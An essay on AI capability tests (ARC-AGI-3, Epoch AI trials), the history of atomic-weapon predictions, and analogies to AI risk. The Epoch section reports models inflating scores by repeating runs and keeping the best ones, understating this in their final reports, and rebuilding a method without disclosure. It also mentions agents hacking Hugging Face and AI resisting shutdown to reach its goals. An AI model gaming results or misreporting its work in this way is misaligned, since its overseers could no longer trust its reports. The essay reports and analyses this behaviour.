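The ARC-AGI tests check whether a system can cope with unfamiliar tasks. In ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, a system plays a series of games on a 64-by-64 coloured grid. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, explain that the system gets a list of legal actions but no rules or stated goal. It has to work out what the shapes are, what its actions do to them and what counts as winning. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with first-time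 human players. It gets 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This is close to François Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning. The best models at first did extremely badly on the new games in ARC-AGI-3, which people can solve.

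| Model | Results reported | Standard setup | With the developer's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March 2026 | 0.51% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.78% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

The two columns differ in the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The adapter also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and shortens long records. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would probably struggle with these games too, so the adapter seems a reasonable aid. ARC Prize uses the standard setup because it is better for comparing models from different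 companies.

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of game levels. ARC Prize found that it did so by turning each game into a compact set of logical rules, written in its own shorthand, which it used to track the game and plan. Yann LeCun thinks language models lack a world model of this general kind, although he means a model of the physical world, which is much messier than the games' coloured grids.

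Human ingenuity still played a large part in the results. Zeng and colleagues built a harness called Schema that has a model write a program for how the game works, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. With the same weights, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13% on the public games without Schema and 95% with it, though Schema gave the model a second attempt at games that had gone badly and kept the better score. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that runs offline on modest hardware. It scored 87% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, the previous test in the series, and 76% on the one for ARC-AGI-3. Frieder similarly attributes these results to many separate choices in design and training, none of which was decisive.

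These engineers knew a lot about what helps a model solve a puzzle. They learned this by trying out their ideas, much as John Smeaton did to improve the steam engine.

Gary Marcus had argued for years that AI needs symbolic world models, and he felt vindicated when GPT-6 Astra produced them. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called its success "great and impressive" but did not accept it as proof of AGI. He wanted to know how robust the ability is, and he expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He was disappointed that outsiders know so little about how the system works, which left him less confident about its abilities and its risks.

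### Where the models still fall short

Two sets of tests by Epoch AI support Marcus's expectation. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test of whether models can invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The human method, self-distillation policy optimization, trains a model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had never seen the paper describing it. Each was asked to beat a strong existing method, with 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access.

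Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the human method. On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Its version also made training much slower, and when Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar training times, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best scores. If a method really scores 50 and chance typically moves a run by about one point either way, the best of ten runs will score about 51.5 on average, even though the method hasn't improved. Both models acknowledged this in their working notes. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but its final report barely mentioned the repeats.

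Newer models had probably seen the paper during training, and Owen and Bye expected the task to be easier for them. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method without saying so, but it still didn't match the original. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild the method and gave up after several failed experiments. So the models had trouble implementing ideas as well as coming up with them.

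The comparison is demanding because Epoch chose a method that had already succeeded, and most human researchers who spent the same resources looking for a new method would probably not find one as good. Even so, the models' misleading reports are a serious weakness, because someone has to check all their work. Another test, in which agents spent six days on the questions behind two unpublished papers, had a similar outcome. The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that most earlier tests covered only narrow tasks with easily verified answers.

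Epoch AI also tested models on its own everyday work. In October, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the standards they would apply to an employee. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top average score, 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

That doesn't mean the models could do 65% of the job. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if a person had submitted it, and the models may have earned their points on the easier requirements. In one experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra limited their output so much that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities, whereas a careful human researcher would have suspected the setup.

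In November Epoch tested six newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher, although they are almost level on the index. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts, and they had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

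### Do the last steps need a theory?

In 2015 Luciano Floridi wrote that nobody had any idea how to begin engineering true AI. Developers still have no adequate theory of intelligence, but their models have since proved famous conjectures and learned unfamiliar games more efficiently than most people. This refutes the claim that AI cannot make major progress without a theory. It is consistent with Deutsch's view that programs would become more useful but that this would not lead to general AI.

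The models are strongest where someone can check the answer easily and weakest where success is a matter of judgement. One of at least two possible explanations is a shortage of feedback. A proof checker can judge thousands of attempts in a day, whereas an experienced researcher needs hours to assess a single research plan and may learn only years later whether it was any good. If that is the whole problem, developers could keep improving their models by collecting more expert judgements or by training other models to give them. They would need good graders, since Sol and Fable 5 showed how readily a model will optimize for a score at the expense of the work, but not a theory of intelligence.

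The other explanation is that the models lack something that more feedback will not supply, such as the ability to create new explanations. In that case, they might keep improving at well-defined problems for years without becoming generally intelligent. The failure to invent a training method fits this explanation, but it also fits the first, because judging which research ideas are promising takes practice and feedback too.

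Recent experience slightly favours the first. Hong and colleagues had to remove a basic chart-making task from their October tests because Fable 5.1 now does it acceptably most of the time, and Epoch has partly automated that step. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling with Slay the Spire, a difficult strategy game, to winning over 90% of runs at its basic level. ARC-AGI-3 seemed to reveal a deep weakness in March that was mostly gone by September. None of these advances required a theory of intelligence first. But people notice the gaps that close, and a gap that did require a new theory would look much like the others until developers had spent a long time failing to close it.

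ARC Prize is preparing a test that comes closer to measuring the disputed ability. According to Faisal, ARC-AGI-4 is due in early 2027 and will target the "invention gap", with tasks that require coming up with new ideas, not just applying known ones. If scores rise as quickly as they did on ARC-AGI-3, it will be harder to argue that building an AI that can invent requires a theory of intelligence. Even high scores might not satisfy Deutsch, who would want the system to choose the problem as well.

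## What could physicists tell about atomic weapons before and after fission?

Atomic energy is a good test of premise (3), that people cannot judge the danger of what they do not understand. Scientists began to speculate about atomic explosives in 1903, eight years before Ernest Rutherford discovered the nucleus and 35 years before anyone knew that a nucleus could split. We can compare what they said at each stage with what they had grounds for saying.

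### 1896–1914: energy that nobody could explain

In 1896 the French physicist Henri Becquerel found that uranium gives off rays even in the dark. Two years later Marie and Pierre Curie discovered radium, which is far more active. Nobody knew where the energy came from. In 1902 Rutherford and the chemist Frederick Soddy, working together in Montreal, concluded that radioactive atoms were turning into atoms of other elements. Kragh (2012), in *Rutherford, Radioactivity, and the Atomic Nucleus*, gives the law they found. If a sample starts with N₀ atoms, the number left after a time t is

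N = N₀ e^(−λt)

Here λ is the rate of decay, which differs from one substance to another. Rutherford and Soddy could use this law without knowing why any atom decays. Physicists could not explain that until they had quantum mechanics in the 1920s.

In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde discovered that radium keeps itself warmer than its surroundings. A gram gives off about 100 calories of heat an hour. With the decay law, anyone can turn this rate into a total:

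- In a year, a gram gives off 100 × 24 × 365, or 876,000 calories.
- Half of any sample of radium decays in about 1,600 years, so λ is 0.693 / 1,600, or 0.00043 per year.
- Over its whole life, the gram therefore releases 876,000 / 0.00043, or about 2 billion calories.
- A gram of TNT releases about 1,000 calories, so radium holds about 2 million times as much energy.

Rutherford and Soddy were more cautious in 1903. According to Kragh, they estimated that a gram of radium gives off at least 15,000 calories a year. Even this lower limit implies that the radium would release about 35,000 times the energy of the same mass of TNT over its full decay.

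Physicists now describe the difference in electronvolts, a unit of energy small enough for single atoms. Chemical reactions rearrange the outer electrons of atoms and usually release a few electronvolts per molecule. A molecule of TNT releases about 10. A radium nucleus releases about 5 million when it decays, and a uranium nucleus releases about 200 million when it splits.

Soddy saw the danger almost at once. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) reports that in 1903 he called the Earth "a storehouse stuffed with explosives, inconceivably more powerful than any we know of", which might need only a suitable detonator. He also knew that the break-up of one radioactive atom did not help to set off the next, as happens with the molecules in a chemical explosive. Radium released its energy over thousands of years, and nobody could speed this up. Rutherford told the US National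 Academy of Sciences in April 1914 that all attempts to change the rate had failed and that controlling it did not look promising.

*From Alchemy to Atomic War* (Sclove, 1989) describes how Soddy's hopes turned to alarm. In *The Interpretation of Radium*, based on lectures from 1908, Soddy imagined people using atomic energy to thaw the poles and farm the deserts, though he admitted that nobody had any hint of how to begin. H. G. Wells read the book in 1913 and based his novel *The World Set Free* on it. In the novel, a scientist learns to release atomic energy in 1933, and in a war in the late 1950s aircraft drop atomic bombs on more than 200 cities. A May 1914 notice in Scientific American, now titled *H. G. Wells Envisions Atomic Bomb 30 Years ahead of Time*, explained that because radioactive substances are always giving off energy, the results would be tremendous if they released it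 with explosive speed. Wells had to invent how this would happen, and his bombs keep exploding, like volcanoes, instead of going off in an instant like real ones.

In November 1915 Soddy asked an audience in Aberdeen to imagine the war then under way being fought with an explosive of which one pound was as powerful as 150 tons of dynamite. His figure was too low, since splitting every nucleus in a pound of uranium-235, the type of uranium in the Hiroshima bomb, would release almost 40 times as much energy. But he could not have known whether anyone could ever make such an explosive. In a 1912 essay, *Transmutation, a Vital Problem of the Future*, he had written that knowledge was confined to a single case, the natural decay of heavy elements into lighter ones.

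Soddy was confident that people would eventually control atomic energy, partly for strange reasons. He speculated that an earlier civilisation had mastered it and destroyed itself, in part because the alchemists' symbol of a serpent eating its own tail seemed to him to fit modern physics so well. Sclove argues that this kind of imagination, together with Soddy's interest in politics, helped him see social dangers that other scientists with the same knowledge overlooked. Sclove may be right, but the alchemists' symbol was not evidence that an atomic bomb would work.

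### 1919–1933: why "moonshine" was good physics

In 1919 Rutherford reported that he had deliberately changed one element into another by firing alpha particles (helium nuclei) at nitrogen. Physicists soon had another way to estimate the energy in atoms, by weighing them. A hydrogen atom weighs 1.008 units, so four weigh 4.032, but a helium atom contains the same ingredients and weighs only about 4. If four hydrogen atoms combined into one helium atom, 0.8% of their mass would turn into energy, which is a great deal of energy by Einstein's formula E = mc². Francis Aston, who did much of the weighing, said in 1922 that the hydrogen in a pint of water could drive the liner *Mauretania* across the Atlantic and back at full speed. He could work this out even though nobody had a way to make hydrogen combine.

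Ten years later, a practical method seemed closer. John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, in Rutherford's laboratory at Cambridge, split lithium nuclei in two by using high voltages to fire protons (hydrogen nuclei) at them. A newspaper article from the time, *LORD RUTHERFORD'S WORK*, reported that each split released a hundred times the energy of the particle that caused it. Rutherford told the press that the experiments had produced nothing of immediate commercial value.

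The trouble was that nearly all the protons missed. Rutherford later said that only one in 100 million split a nucleus, and that each split released about 17 million electronvolts. If every proton carried a million electronvolts, the calculation would be:

- Energy in: 100 million protons × 1 million electronvolts = 10¹⁴ electronvolts
- Energy out: 1 split × 17 million electronvolts = 1.7 × 10⁷ electronvolts

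The experimenters would therefore put in about 6 million times as much energy as they got out. To break even, they would need one proton in 17 to split a nucleus. Ernest Lawrence, who was building accelerators in California, called this "purely a matter of marksmanship". Einstein compared it to shooting birds in the dark in a place with few birds. Einstein was closer to the truth. Better aim would not stop protons from losing most of their energy to the electrons they pass, or stop nuclei from repelling them, since both have a positive charge.

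Rutherford's famous dismissal of atomic power in September 1933 rested on this sort of calculation. Whether he was right depends on which account of his words is accurate. In the version that Badash and colleagues quote, he called it moonshine to say that people could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal" and "with our present knowledge". *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), *Nature*'s report of the meeting, has no such qualification and describes hopes of getting power from transmutation as "the merest moonshine". The qualified claim was correct, but the unqualified one also ruled out methods that nobody had tried, which his figures for protons could not support.

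James Chadwick, a colleague of Rutherford's, had already discovered the neutron, to which the figures did not apply. It has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. In a lecture in January 1936, Rutherford repeated his doubts about proton beams but said that neutrons opened up new possibilities, if someone could find a way to produce slow ones using little energy. His private opinion was evidently less settled than the newspapers suggested, since around 1930 he had told Maurice Hankey, secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence, that nuclear experiments might one day matter for the country's defence.

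### 1933–1938: a chain reaction without a fuel

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany when Hitler came to power, read about Rutherford's speech in a London newspaper and was irritated by it. In Szilard's account, quoted in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), he had the idea of a chain reaction as he crossed a street. If some element gave out two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough piece of it could sustain such a reaction, which could supply power on an industrial scale or make a bomb. There is some doubt about whether this happened that day and whether he was already thinking of a reaction that would grow exponentially.

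A chain reaction avoids the problem in Rutherford's calculation only if it produces its own neutrons, because then the experimenter has to supply only the first one. Szilard also suggested to Rutherford a chain reaction that used alpha particles and protons, and later told his friend Edward Teller that he "was thrown out of Rutherford's office". Rutherford had good reason to be unimpressed, since so few of those particles ever hit a nucleus.

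Szilard applied for a patent on the neutron chain reaction in the spring of 1934. The principle was correct, but he wrongly thought it would work in beryllium. He later hoped indium would work, but it didn't either. In late December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, to which he had assigned the patent to keep it secret, and asked to withdraw the patent. A month later he learned that uranium could split, and cabled the Admiralty to ignore his letter.

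Neither Szilard nor anyone else could deduce from the idea of a chain reaction whether a suitable element existed. In 1934 the Soviet physicist Lev Landau said that getting atomic energy with charged particles looked like science fiction, but that if someone found a neutron reaction that released more neutrons, "one is all set". Niels Bohr, perhaps the leading theorist of the nucleus, was more pessimistic in 1936, saying that the goal of using nuclear energy seemed to get more remote as physicists learned more. He was right about the reactions they knew of, but fission had not yet been discovered.

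Physicists had been splitting uranium since 1934 without realising it. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and found several new kinds of radioactivity, which most researchers attributed to elements heavier than uranium. The German chemist Ida Noddack suggested in the same year that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but nobody showed that she was right for another four years. According to Ord, her paper offered no proof and had little influence.

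Badash and colleagues explain that hardly any specialists expected a heavy nucleus to break in two, because in four decades of experiments no one had seen a nucleus lose anything larger than an alpha particle. Even the optimists hoped only to make known processes more efficient. Aston's measurements of atomic weights were already good enough to show that a heavy nucleus would release energy if it split, but few people had thought to ask whether it could split.

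The evidence that changed physicists' minds came from chemistry. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were trying to identify a substance they had made in Berlin by bombarding uranium. They thought it was radium. Radium behaves much like barium, so they used barium to carry it out of the solution and then tried to separate the two. They could not, because the substance was itself barium, whose atoms are little more than half as heavy as uranium atoms.

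Hahn wrote to his former colleague Lise Meitner, who had escaped to Sweden. She and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out an explanation over Christmas. A nucleus behaves somewhat like a drop of liquid. When it absorbs a neutron it may stretch, and the positive charges at its two ends then push each other apart until the nucleus breaks. Meitner and Frisch calculated the energy of the fragments from this repulsion, and again from the mass that would disappear. Both methods gave about 200 million electronvolts.

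When Frisch told Bohr about fission, Bohr said, "Oh, what fools we have been!" At Berkeley, Robert Oppenheimer responded to the news with a theoretical proof that fission was impossible. A few hours later a colleague showed him the measurements, and within minutes he suggested that a splitting nucleus should also release neutrons. He was soon talking about bombs. Ord counts only two people, Szilard and Landau, who had thought of a neutron chain reaction in the six years before fission was known. Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer each thought of it within about a week of hearing about fission.

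### Eighty doublings

In March and April 1939, researchers in Paris and New York estimated that each fission releases between 2 and 3.5 neutrons on average. The correct figure is about 2.5. Some of these neutrons escape or are absorbed without causing another fission. Suppose that two of them always succeed. One fission then causes two, those cause four, and so on:

- A kilogram of uranium-235 contains 6.02 × 10²³ × 1,000 / 235 nuclei, or about 2.56 × 10²⁴.
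- After n doublings, the total number of fissions so far is 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1.
- When n is 80, the total is about 2.42 × 10²⁴, or 94% of the nuclei in the kilogram.

About 80 doublings are therefore enough to consume the kilogram, which would release as much energy as 20,000 tons of TNT. A fast neutron moves at about 10⁹ centimetres a second. If it travels 2.6 centimetres before it splits a nucleus, each doubling takes 2.6 billionths of a second, and all 80 take about a fifth of a millionth of a second.

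The chain reaction releases nearly all its energy at the end. After 70 doublings, the uranium has released only about a thousandth of that energy, or some 20 tons of TNT. If the hot metal expands and stops the reaction ten doublings early, the explosion is a thousand times weaker. Slow neutrons are therefore no use in a bomb. They travel thousands of times more slowly than fast ones, so the uranium would blow itself apart before much of it had split. Ord notes that American researchers overlooked this for two years, until British colleagues told them.

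This arithmetic shows that a small amount of uranium could destroy a city, but it doesn't give the strength of a particular bomb, which depends on how long the metal holds together. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 51 kilograms of uranium-235 and exploded with the force of roughly 13,000 tons of TNT, which implies that only about 1.3% of the uranium-235 split.

### How much uranium, and at what cost?

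A chain reaction also needs enough uranium in one place. Neutrons start throughout the volume of a lump of uranium but escape through its surface. If the lump's radius doubles, its volume grows eightfold and its surface only fourfold, so a smaller share of the neutrons escapes. At the critical mass, just enough neutrons stay inside to keep the reaction going.

Most early discussion concerned ordinary uranium, of which only 0.7% is uranium-235. At the beginning of 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees working in Birmingham, asked what would happen with a lump of pure uranium-235. In a note to the British government, Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, made these assumptions:

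- Each fission releases 2.3 neutrons.
- Each nucleus presents a target of 10⁻²³ square centimetres to a passing neutron. Physicists call this area the cross-section.
- The metal weighs 15 grams per cubic centimetre.

They calculated from the cross-section and the density that a neutron would travel 2.6 centimetres on average before it split a nucleus. In their theory, the critical radius was 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 centimetres. At a density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre, a ball of that radius weighs 4/3 × π × 2.1³ × 15, or about 580 grams, which they gave as 600.

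The modern figure is about 46 kilograms, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, so Frisch and Peierls's estimate was too low by a factor of 77. The main cause was the cross-section, which nobody had yet measured for fast neutrons in pure uranium-235. It is about an eighth of what they assumed. A neutron therefore travels about eight times as far before it splits a nucleus, and by their method the ball would have to be eight times as wide and some 500 times as heavy. Other mistakes partly made up for this. They ignored the way neutrons bounce off nuclei without splitting them, which keeps the neutrons in the metal for longer, and they assumed a density that was too low. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) describes their analysis as fundamentally sound despite the error, which seems fair, since their method was right and the error came mainly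 from the cross-section.

Frisch and Peierls were wrong about how much uranium a bomb needed, but right that an aircraft could carry one. An aircraft can carry a bomb containing 46 kilograms of uranium, or several times that. In August 1939, Einstein had warned President Roosevelt, in a letter drafted by Szilard, that an atomic bomb might have to travel by ship. Frisch and Peierls also predicted that their bomb would equal about 1,000 tons of dynamite and probably destroy the centre of a big city. Their note led the British government to set up the MAUD committee, which reported in July 1941.

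Ord compares the early estimates with what the United States later needed.

| Estimate | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Francis Perrin, May 1939 | Critical mass of 44 tons, or 13 tons inside a material that reflects neutrons | About 46 kg of uranium-235 without a reflector |
| Niels Bohr, 1939 | Impossible without turning the United States into "one huge factory" | At its peak, 0.4% of GDP and 0.2% of the workforce |
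| Frisch and Peierls, early 1940 | Critical mass of "a pound or two" | About 46 kg without a reflector |
| MAUD report, July 1941 | 10 kg of uranium-235 per bomb | 64 kg of uranium, 80% of it uranium-235, though less would have worked |
| MAUD report | Explosion equal to 3,600 tons of TNT | About 13,000 tons |
| MAUD report | $20 million for a plant making ten bombs a year | At least $870 million, over 40 times as much |
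| MAUD report | Running costs of $1.4 million per bomb | About $97 million, or 70 times as much |

Ord lists Perrin's figure of 44 tons as an estimate for uranium-235, but Perrin calculated it for a compound of ordinary uranium. The estimate fell to a pound or two in nine months mostly because the later calculation was for a different material.

By 1941 the physicists' estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed and how large the explosion would be were within a factor of about six of the true values, but their cost estimates were much too low. The two main kinds of uranium are chemically identical, so a factory has to separate them by their tiny difference in weight, and nobody had ever done this on an industrial scale. The MAUD committee could use nuclear theory to estimate roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, but not what the pumps and buildings would cost. Bohr was also worried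 about separation, but he overestimated the effort it would take. When he later saw the size of the American programme, which employed about 125,000 people at its peak, he joked that he had been right.

In May 1940, American physicists predicted from theory that element 94, later named plutonium, should be suitable for a bomb, months before anyone isolated it in early 1941. But they did not foresee that the plutonium from their reactors would contain an impurity that could set off the reaction too soon. The simple design they had planned, in which a gun fires one piece of metal into another, was too slow to prevent this. They had to develop a much harder method that uses explosives to crush a ball of plutonium from all sides.

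A single bad measurement could also mislead people who understood the theory. Researchers in Britain and Germany wrongly concluded that graphite was unsuitable for slowing neutrons in a reactor. The Americans corrected the British, but the Germans never discovered their mistake and depended instead on scarce heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged.

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

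Some scientists wondered from the beginning whether an atomic explosion might spread without limit. Rutherford joked in 1903 that the right detonator might turn the whole Earth into helium. In 1922 Aston mentioned that all the water on the planet might explode, but thought this too unlikely to consider seriously. Neither man could calculate the chance of such a catastrophe or rule it out, because nobody yet knew how fast nuclear reactions go at a given temperature.

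Rutherford once reassured a friend with a different argument. He wrote that if such a disaster were possible, it should already have happened on a planet this old. The lack of past disasters is good evidence about events that have had many chances to occur naturally, but balls of nearly pure uranium-235 do not form in nature. Frisch made a similar mistake in 1939, when a colleague suggested that fission might lead to a chain reaction. He thought it could not, because uranium deposits still existed. French scientists discovered in 1972 that a deposit in what is now Gabon had sustained a slow chain reaction about two billion years ago.

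In the summer of 1942, Teller, who was working with Oppenheimer on bomb design, noticed that an atomic explosion would be hotter than anything that had ever occurred on Earth. The heat might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air or hydrogen nuclei in the sea, and the energy released might heat the surrounding air or water enough for the reaction to continue. Oppenheimer took the idea seriously enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who recalled thinking that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

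For such a fire to spread, nuclear reactions in the heated air would have to release energy faster than the air lost it. Further calculations soon convinced Teller and the others that this would not happen, and that the danger had seemed possible only because his first assumptions were so pessimistic. Because of wartime secrecy, no outside scientist checked the work. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller gave a fuller analysis in a 1946 report, a year after the first bombs had exploded. They also concluded that the reaction would not spread, because hot air radiates its energy away too quickly. But they recommended further work, since the argument was complicated and lacked good experimental data.

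German scientists faced a similar question. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled asking the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a fission chain reaction could definitely be kept under control. Speer said Heisenberg gave no final answer.

Ord doubts that the American calculations were enough, because of a mistake that scientists at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, made 12 years later. They were preparing Castle Bravo, a test of a hydrogen bomb fuelled by lithium, and predicted an explosion equal to about 5 million tons of TNT. They expected one kind of lithium in the fuel, lithium-6, to contribute to the explosion and the other, lithium-7, to do almost nothing. But fast neutrons also break up lithium-7, which produces more fuel for the bomb. On 1 March 1954 the bomb exploded with about three times the predicted force and more than 1,000 times the force of the Hiroshima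 bomb. Radioactive fallout reached people on nearby islands and a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew died.

Ord points out that the scientists had spent longer on this calculation than on the one in 1942, and by 1954 they knew more about the reactions involved. He argues that in 1942 they would have needed less than a 1% chance of a major error, and that Castle Bravo makes such confidence hard to justify. We cannot work out from one mistake how often such calculations go wrong. The designers of Castle Bravo were trying to predict the most likely result, whereas the 1946 report made assumptions that favoured ignition and still found that the fire would go out, so it would take a larger error to overturn that conclusion. But Castle Bravo shows that experts can leave out an important reaction, and a safety margin calculated from the known reactions gives limited protection against that.

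### What the heat of radium could not reveal

By 1903, physicists had used the calorimeter, an instrument that measures heat, to establish that atoms contain vastly more energy than any explosive. They did not need a theory of the nucleus to do this. Whether people could release the energy quickly depended on how many neutrons uranium releases per fission, which no one knew until 1939. If the average were below one, uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and some physicists hoped in 1939 that the number would be too small. Radium would have given off the same heat in 1903 whatever the number was, so Soddy would have had the same reasons to give his warning.

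Scientists in the 1920s drew very different conclusions from much the same evidence. Robert Millikan, the head of Caltech, was convinced that people could not do any "titanic physical damage" with atomic energy. He argued that only radioactive elements would release energy by breaking up, and that these make up less than 1% of matter. But less than 1% of the Earth's crust is still an enormous quantity, and a bomb needs only kilograms. In 1924 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane thought that people would eventually release useful amounts of atomic energy, but only after they had travelled to the Moon, whereas the bomb actually came 24 years before the first Moon landing.

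In 1922 the Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky called human control of atomic energy inevitable, but he was more careful about the date, writing that it might come in the near future or only after a century. Wells came closest on timing, with a discovery in 1933 and a war in the 1950s, but he was writing fiction, and people remember his dates because they were nearly right.

Premise (3) is therefore too strong. Long before fission was discovered, physicists had good grounds for saying that an atomic weapon, if anyone could make one, would be far more destructive than any existing weapon. But they had no good way to estimate how likely anyone was to make one, when, or how much material it would take. Within a few years of the discovery, they could settle how likely it was and estimate the amount of uranium to within a factor of ten, but they still could not work out the cost.

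## Is AI today comparable to physics before fission?

Physicists in 1903 had good reasons to fear atomic explosives even without a theory of the nucleus, whereas nobody had any a century earlier. The conclusions people can draw from comparing AI to atomic energy therefore depend on which date they choose. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that they use quite different parts of it. Several cover the years between the discovery of fission and the first atomic test, when scientists knew that a bomb was possible in theory. More recent works often focus on the treaties and inspections of later decades. Hatz thinks this shift may reflect the speed of AI's development, and she warns that the most relevant comparison might change faster than researchers can study it.

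### Which date fits AI?

| Date | What physicists knew | AI would be at this point if |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | Nothing about energy inside atoms | nobody had any evidence about what general AI could do |
| 1903 | How much energy radium gives off, but no way to release it quickly | people knew that general intelligence brings great power, but not how to build it |
| 1933 | A possible mechanism, the chain reaction, but no element that would sustain it | people could describe how a catastrophe might happen, but not whether real systems meet the conditions |
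| 1939 | That uranium splits and releases extra neutrons | experiments had shown the mechanism at work, so that people could calculate its effects |

It is hard to argue that AI is still where physics was in 1800. Horses are faster than humans and gorillas are stronger, but both now live mostly where people let them, mainly because of human intelligence. Some AI systems can also prove famous conjectures. A sceptic would have to show that general AI will be so unlike both people and present systems that neither is any guide to it. That would be strange, because the usual definitions of general AI refer to human abilities.

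For most of its history, AI was comparable to physics in 1903. The human brain showed that a physical system could have general intelligence, much as radium showed that atoms contain enormous energy, but nobody knew how to use either fact. However, physicists in 1903 could say that radium holds about 2 million times as much energy as TNT, whereas nobody can say how many times more capable than a person a machine could become.

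People who think AI has reached 1933 can point to two possible mechanisms for a catastrophe. One is that AI systems might improve AI systems. Suppose that one unit of improvement enables a system to find k further units, each of which leads to k more. The total is then

1 + k + k² + k³ + …

If k is 0.5, the total is 2, so the process soon dies out. If k is 0.9, the total is 10. If k is 1 or more, the total keeps growing until something else stops it. The same arithmetic applies to neutrons in uranium, and in 1933 Leo Szilard did not know whether any element had a high enough k. Nobody knows k for AI either. It might fall as researchers use up the easy improvements, or rise as the systems get better at research. When Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method, their methods fell well short of a recent human one, but that doesn't show how later models will do.

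The other mechanism is that an AI system may pursue exactly the goal it was given and ignore everything else people care about, as UnHerd explains. Whatever the goal is, the system is more likely to achieve it if it gains resources and avoids being switched off. This is no longer pure guesswork, since by Yann LeCun's account the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face were doing what their operators had asked. But that incident was far less serious than human extinction, and nobody has measured anything that would settle whether a more capable system would cause extinction.

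For loss of control, then, AI today is probably comparable to physics around 1933. For misuse, the comparable date is later, because it is already clear how a criminal could use a system that finds flaws in software. Even a much later date would leave room for surprises. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) gives the example of the 1954 Castle Bravo test, in which outstanding scientists had a theory of the reactions involved but still overlooked "a deadly possibility latent in nature".

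### An alien's warning

In September 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, discussed online how much anyone can learn about AI from the history of other technologies. Bensinger imagined an alien visiting Earth in 1800 and announcing that totally new physics would one day let humans build bombs powerful enough to destroy cities. He asked how likely people should have considered it that such a bomb would set fire to the atmosphere or destroy the Earth in some other way.

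Bensinger thought people in 1800 could have learned almost nothing about the bomb's power from the history of technology. They could have studied how quickly ships and buildings had grown, but the bomb's power would depend on physics that nobody had investigated. He allowed that they might have had some good reason to suspect that the Earth would survive, but not to be confident of it.

Shah would have started with a reference class, a set of past cases that gives an initial probability. If one in 20 past technologies had a sudden and very large effect, he would start at about 5% and adjust as he learned more. His example was the claim that Alice, a stranger, has a fake skeleton hidden in her home. Most people don't, so the probability is below 10%. It rises a little if Alice loves Halloween, and a lot if she runs a haunted house every year.

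The size of each adjustment depends on how much more often the new detail appears when the claim is true than when it is false. A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. If a detail is twice as common when the claim is true, the odds become 2 to 19, or about 10%. If it is ten times as common, they become 10 to 19, or about 34%. Shah gave no such figures, but he agreed that "totally new physics" was an important detail and that people in 1800 should have moved away from 5% because of it. He would still have given the reference class some weight, in case there was an unknown reason why sudden large effects are rare in every field.

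For AI, Shah also started with a probability near 5%, and he saw no detail that called for a big change. This was the probability of a sudden jump in AI's capabilities or effects, not of human extinction. He remarked that the alien story seemed to conflate two nearly unrelated things, a technology's intended effect and a disastrous side effect.

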